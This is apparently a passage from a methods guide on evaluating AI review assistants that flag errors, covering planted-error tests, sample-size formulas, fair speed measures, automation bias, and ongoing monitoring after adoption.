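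Models can do much of the work of planting errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026; not the Nguyen who studied highlights), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers in five steps. A program listed places where an error could go, and a model wrote the altered text and explained what was wrong with it. The program then dropped edits that changed nothing or broke the file. A second model dropped edits that looked like typos or left the text true, and the program inserted the rest.

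The researchers then checked 40 of the surviving errors by hand. They judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. Including the other seven in the count can make reviewers look less accurate than they are. If reviewers find 45% of the valid errors and none of the other seven, the measured rate is only 37%. Before the trial, a person who knows the subject should therefore check every planted error against the original and the source, and a second person should confirm that someone with the same materials could find it.

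Planted errors can also be easier to detect than real ones. In *CLFEC* (2026), a study of Chinese professional writing, two annotators each judged 71.5% of the planted errors to look natural, compared with 89.5% and 79.5% of real errors. A team can run the same check in an afternoon. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that an assistant with web search might find the original paper and compare it with the altered copy. The team should therefore use unpublished reports or block access to the originals.

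Before anyone sees the results, the team needs a rule for what counts as finding an error. Nguyen and colleagues required a comment to quote the altered passage and explain the problem the alteration introduced. By that rule, a reviewer who marks "420" as clumsy style hasn't found the contradiction. Whoever applies the rule shouldn't know which reviewers had flags.

The test should report results separately for each kind of error, because an overall score doesn't show how much they differ. The best system in that study scored 72% overall, but it found 85% of flaws in experimental design and 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers.

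### Natural errors may be much harder

Iwamoto and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on planted errors and on 147 real ones from the corrections. Its F1 for marking which words were wrong was 0.52 on the planted errors and 0.17 on the real ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which compared models that review code, found a larger gap. The best model's F1 was 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real changes to software.

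Both gaps reflect more than the difficulty of the errors. The errors Nikkei later had to correct had already got past its editors, so the easy ones were gone. GPT-5.4 also had no access to sources, whereas an assistant for drug reports would. In real code, a model may flag a bug that nobody has fixed yet, and a scorer who knows only about the fixed bug could count that flag as false. Still, the drops are large enough that a team shouldn't expect its results on planted errors to hold in ordinary work.

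The bias may also favour the assistant over the reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors written by models may be the kind that models detect. If so, the trial would overestimate the assistant's recall. Having people write some of the errors and a model from another company write the rest should reduce this bias.

A more direct remedy is to add some unaltered reports. The team collects every fault that any reviewer or the assistant reports in them, removes the names of whoever reported it, and has specialists decide whether it is a real fault. This can't measure true recall because it leaves out faults that everyone missed, but it shows whether reviewers with flags find more natural faults than reviewers without them.

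### How many planted faults?

Suppose the team expects flags to raise the share of planted faults found from 27% to 45%, the rise that Saunders and colleagues saw with critiques. It has to choose two error rates for the trial itself. The significance level is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real, usually 80%. The number of planted faults needed in each group is then

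n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.27, p₂ is 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.36. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 111 faults with flags and 111 without.

That assumes 111 unrelated judgements per group, as if a different person had looked for each fault. If each reviewer makes ten, a careful reviewer will do well on most of them and a careless one badly. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is 0 if one reviewer's judgements are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each reviewer finds either everything or nothing. The sample has to grow by a factor of

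1 + (judgements per reviewer − 1) × intraclass correlation.

If each reviewer makes ten judgements and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and the team needs about 161 faults per group, or 17 reviewers. With a correlation of 0.2, it needs 311 faults and 32 reviewers. A small pilot can give a rough idea of the correlation. Reusing a few faults for many reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewers may all miss the same hard fault.

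The analysis also has to account for the same person doing several tasks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) simulated studies in which 16 people each did 15 tasks. When the calculation ignored who had done which task, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

Other questions need very different numbers. These use the same formula, before any allowance for repeated judgements:

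| Difference to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|
| Faults found: 27% without flags, 45% with them | 111 |
| Faults found: 27% without flags, 36% with them | 417 |
| Faults found: 40% by the assistant alone, 45% by reviewers with its flags | about 1,530 |
| Sound passages marked as faulty: 10% without a false flag, 25% with one | 100 |

Halving the expected difference nearly quadruples the sample needed. The comparison in the third row, which tests whether the reviewers add anything to the flags, is the hardest to establish. Comparing reviewers and flags on exactly the same faults reduces the sample needed somewhat. Even so, a small team will often be able to show that flags help its reviewers but not that its reviewers improve on the flags, and it should then report the second question as open.

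The last row shows why false flags need to be planned for separately. A trial with 161 planted faults and six false flags provides almost no evidence about over-reliance. Among the papers on long generated texts that Mei and colleagues reviewed, the median evaluation used 170 samples. Divided between two groups, that would be too few for any row of this table.

### Measuring speed fairly

"Faster" can mean less time per report, per real fault found or per correct final judgement. In this invented example, the three measures disagree:

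| | Without flags | Flags and full reading | Flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per report | 60 min | 66 min | 20 min |
| Real faults found per report | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Time per real fault found | 30 min | 22 min | 8 min |
| Correct final judgements | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| Time per correct final judgement | 80 min | 100 min | 40 min |

Measures of time mean little without the number of errors that get through. Reviewers who get flags and still read everything take longer per report than reviewers without flags, but less time per fault found. They also take longer per correct judgement, because false flags lead them to fail some good reports. Reviewers who check only the flags are fastest on all three measures, but half of their final judgements are wrong. Tossing a coin for each report would be faster still, at a few seconds per correct judgement.

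Timing should start when the reviewer opens the report and end when they submit the score, including time spent waiting for flags and dismissing false ones. The result also depends on how the times are averaged. If flags lengthen a 10-minute review to 12 minutes and shorten a 100-minute one to 80, the average of the two percentage changes is zero, but the total falls from 110 minutes to 92. Lijo reanalysed a study of programmers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that the same 246 tasks supported a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average. A team usually wants to know the total time, since it pays for the hours worked.

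Lijo proposes combining time saved and extra errors into a break-even point. If an assistant saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes per hundred tasks, or 600 minutes per extra error. It is worth using only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to check at all. In Lijo's main example, checking all nine figures in a business brief takes 27 minutes, and an undetected error leads to 10 hours (600 minutes) of lost time. If a full check catches every error, checking every brief saves time when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error. If reviewers catch only 45% of errors, as they did with the planted faults above, the threshold rises to 27/(600 × 0.45), or 10%.

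The rule requires knowing the error rate, and Lijo's experiment shows what can happen when the assumed rate is wrong. The reviewers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. With errors in 30% of the briefs, a reviewer model that knew the true rate missed none of them. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it usually checked nothing, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Based on the times Lijo assigned to checking and later work, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

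A team that wants to stop checking therefore needs its own evidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, it needs about 3/q thoroughly checked texts in a row without an error, or about 67 texts for a rate of 4.5%.

### Agreement that comes from the flags

Teams often treat agreement between reviewers as a sign of good judgement, but flags can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose two reviewers judge 20 doubtful passages. Unaided, each is right on 70% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, so they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If both instead accept an assistant's opinion on every passage, and that opinion is right on 12 of the 20, their agreement rises to 100% while their accuracy falls to 60%.

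Schroeder and colleagues saw this rise in agreement in their experiment on labelling themes. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose was 8% when nobody had seen the labels beforehand and 38% when the interface had highlighted them. The researchers point out that measures of agreement inevitably rise when everyone sees the same suggestions, so higher agreement supports the labels only if the suggestions are better than the workers' own judgements.

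The team should measure reviewers' accuracy on planted faults and false flags, and how often reviewers make the same mistake. If two reviewers each miss 40% of the faults for unrelated reasons, both miss 16%, so the second reviewer catches a further 24%. If both miss the same 35%, the second catches only a further 5%. Some faults are hard for everyone, so the team should compare pairs who see the assistant's flags with pairs of unaided reviewers. If shared misses are more common among the pairs with flags, the flags are probably leading both reviewers to miss the same faults, and a second reviewer adds little.

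Agreement is still informative when the judgements are independent. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling texts in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making their first judgements. A team that does the same can calculate agreement from those first judgements.

### The question put to the experts

Teams also decide whether to trust a model by comparing its scores with those of experts, and the result depends heavily on what they ask the experts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scores research reports on four qualities. One of them, answer recall, is the share of the necessary points that a report covers.

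Four computer science experts chose questions near their own fields and compared the reports in groups of three. They ranked the reports by overall preference and rated how well each one covered what they expected. The researchers converted the rankings and ratings into pairwise comparisons, then checked whether the expert and the model favoured the same report in each pair.

| Experts' judgement compared with the model's answer-recall score | Experts near the topic | Experts on their own questions |
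|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Coverage of expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |

The reports and the model's scores were the same in both rows. Someone who collected only preferences would have concluded that the model can't judge coverage, when the experts' preferences mostly depended on other things. The study is small, with 60 pairs in the first column and 75 in the second, but a gap of over 30 points in both columns is unlikely to be due to chance.

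For the drug reports, a trial of flags for missing content should therefore ask reviewers what is missing rather than which report they prefer. Specific questions take longer to answer. The experts took 45–50 minutes to compare three reports when they gave only a preference, and about 90 minutes when they also rated each quality.

Averaged over many questions, overall preferences ranked the six report-writing systems in roughly the same order as the model did, but they were a poor guide to individual reports. A team can therefore use preferences to choose a writer model, but can't rely on them to decide whether a particular report is fit to publish.

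The choice of experts and reports also affects the result. When experts saw the model's reasons for disagreeing with them about whether a passage was relevant, experts judging reports near their field switched to the model's answer more often than experts judging reports on their own questions, who tended to call the difference subjective. So the trial should use people with the same expertise as the eventual reviewers. Agreement was higher when the systems clearly differed in quality, so a test with one excellent report and one terrible one will make almost any method look reliable.

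The rule for counting ties can change the reported agreement rate. Experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs when a tie counted as disagreeing with a preference, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule. The paper describes the lenient rule as half credit, but that could add at most 22.5 points, not the 27.9 reported, so the exact calculation is unclear. The team should choose such rules before it sees the data.

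### Checks after adoption

A trial's results may no longer hold if the assistant, the reports or the reviewers change. In the DeepMind study, for example, quotations stopped helping once reviewers had practice. Small routine checks can catch such changes.

The team should keep planting new errors, including false flags, in copies of ordinary reports. Reviewers should know that tests occur but not which reports are tests, and the altered copies must never leave the team. Twenty planted errors a month are enough to detect a collapse in reviewers' detection rate but not a gradual decline. If reviewers find 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so the team should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

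The second is to have some reports judged again without flags, by someone who hasn't seen them. Khosravi and Huo call these replays and recommend also replaying some tasks with the model alone, so that the team keeps comparing all three conditions. A program should choose the reports at random, using known probabilities. The team can replay long or doubtful reports more often, as long as it corrects for that afterwards. For example, if it replays one in five long reports and one in twenty short ones, each replayed long report counts five times in the average and each replayed short one twenty times.

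Existing records of how often reviewers agree with the AI can also give an early warning that they are checking less. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, had eight readers at two British hospital trusts accept or reject an AI's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one site and rose at the other. The researchers take the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, but the readers may instead have learned when the AI was right. Planting false flags would show which explanation is correct, because reviewers who accept more of them over time are checking less.

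The same study used a cumulative sum chart to monitor the AI's output. The chart adds up evidence from each case that the AI has started reporting a finding much more or much less often than expected, and gives a signal when the total crosses a limit. A team could chart the number of flags of each kind per report, adjusted for length. A sudden fall in flags about missing content might mean that the reports have improved or that an update has made the assistant worse, so the team would need to investigate to find out which.

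Some changes call for a new test even if nothing seems wrong. When the assistant changes, the team can first run the new version alone on a private set of planted errors, which takes hours rather than weeks, and repeat the trial with reviewers if its precision or recall has moved. When the writer model changes, the old planted errors may no longer resemble the errors it makes, so the team has to collect natural errors again and base new planted ones on them. When reviewers gain experience or new people join, the assistant's scores stay the same, so the team has to compare reviewers with and without flags again to find out whether the flags still help.
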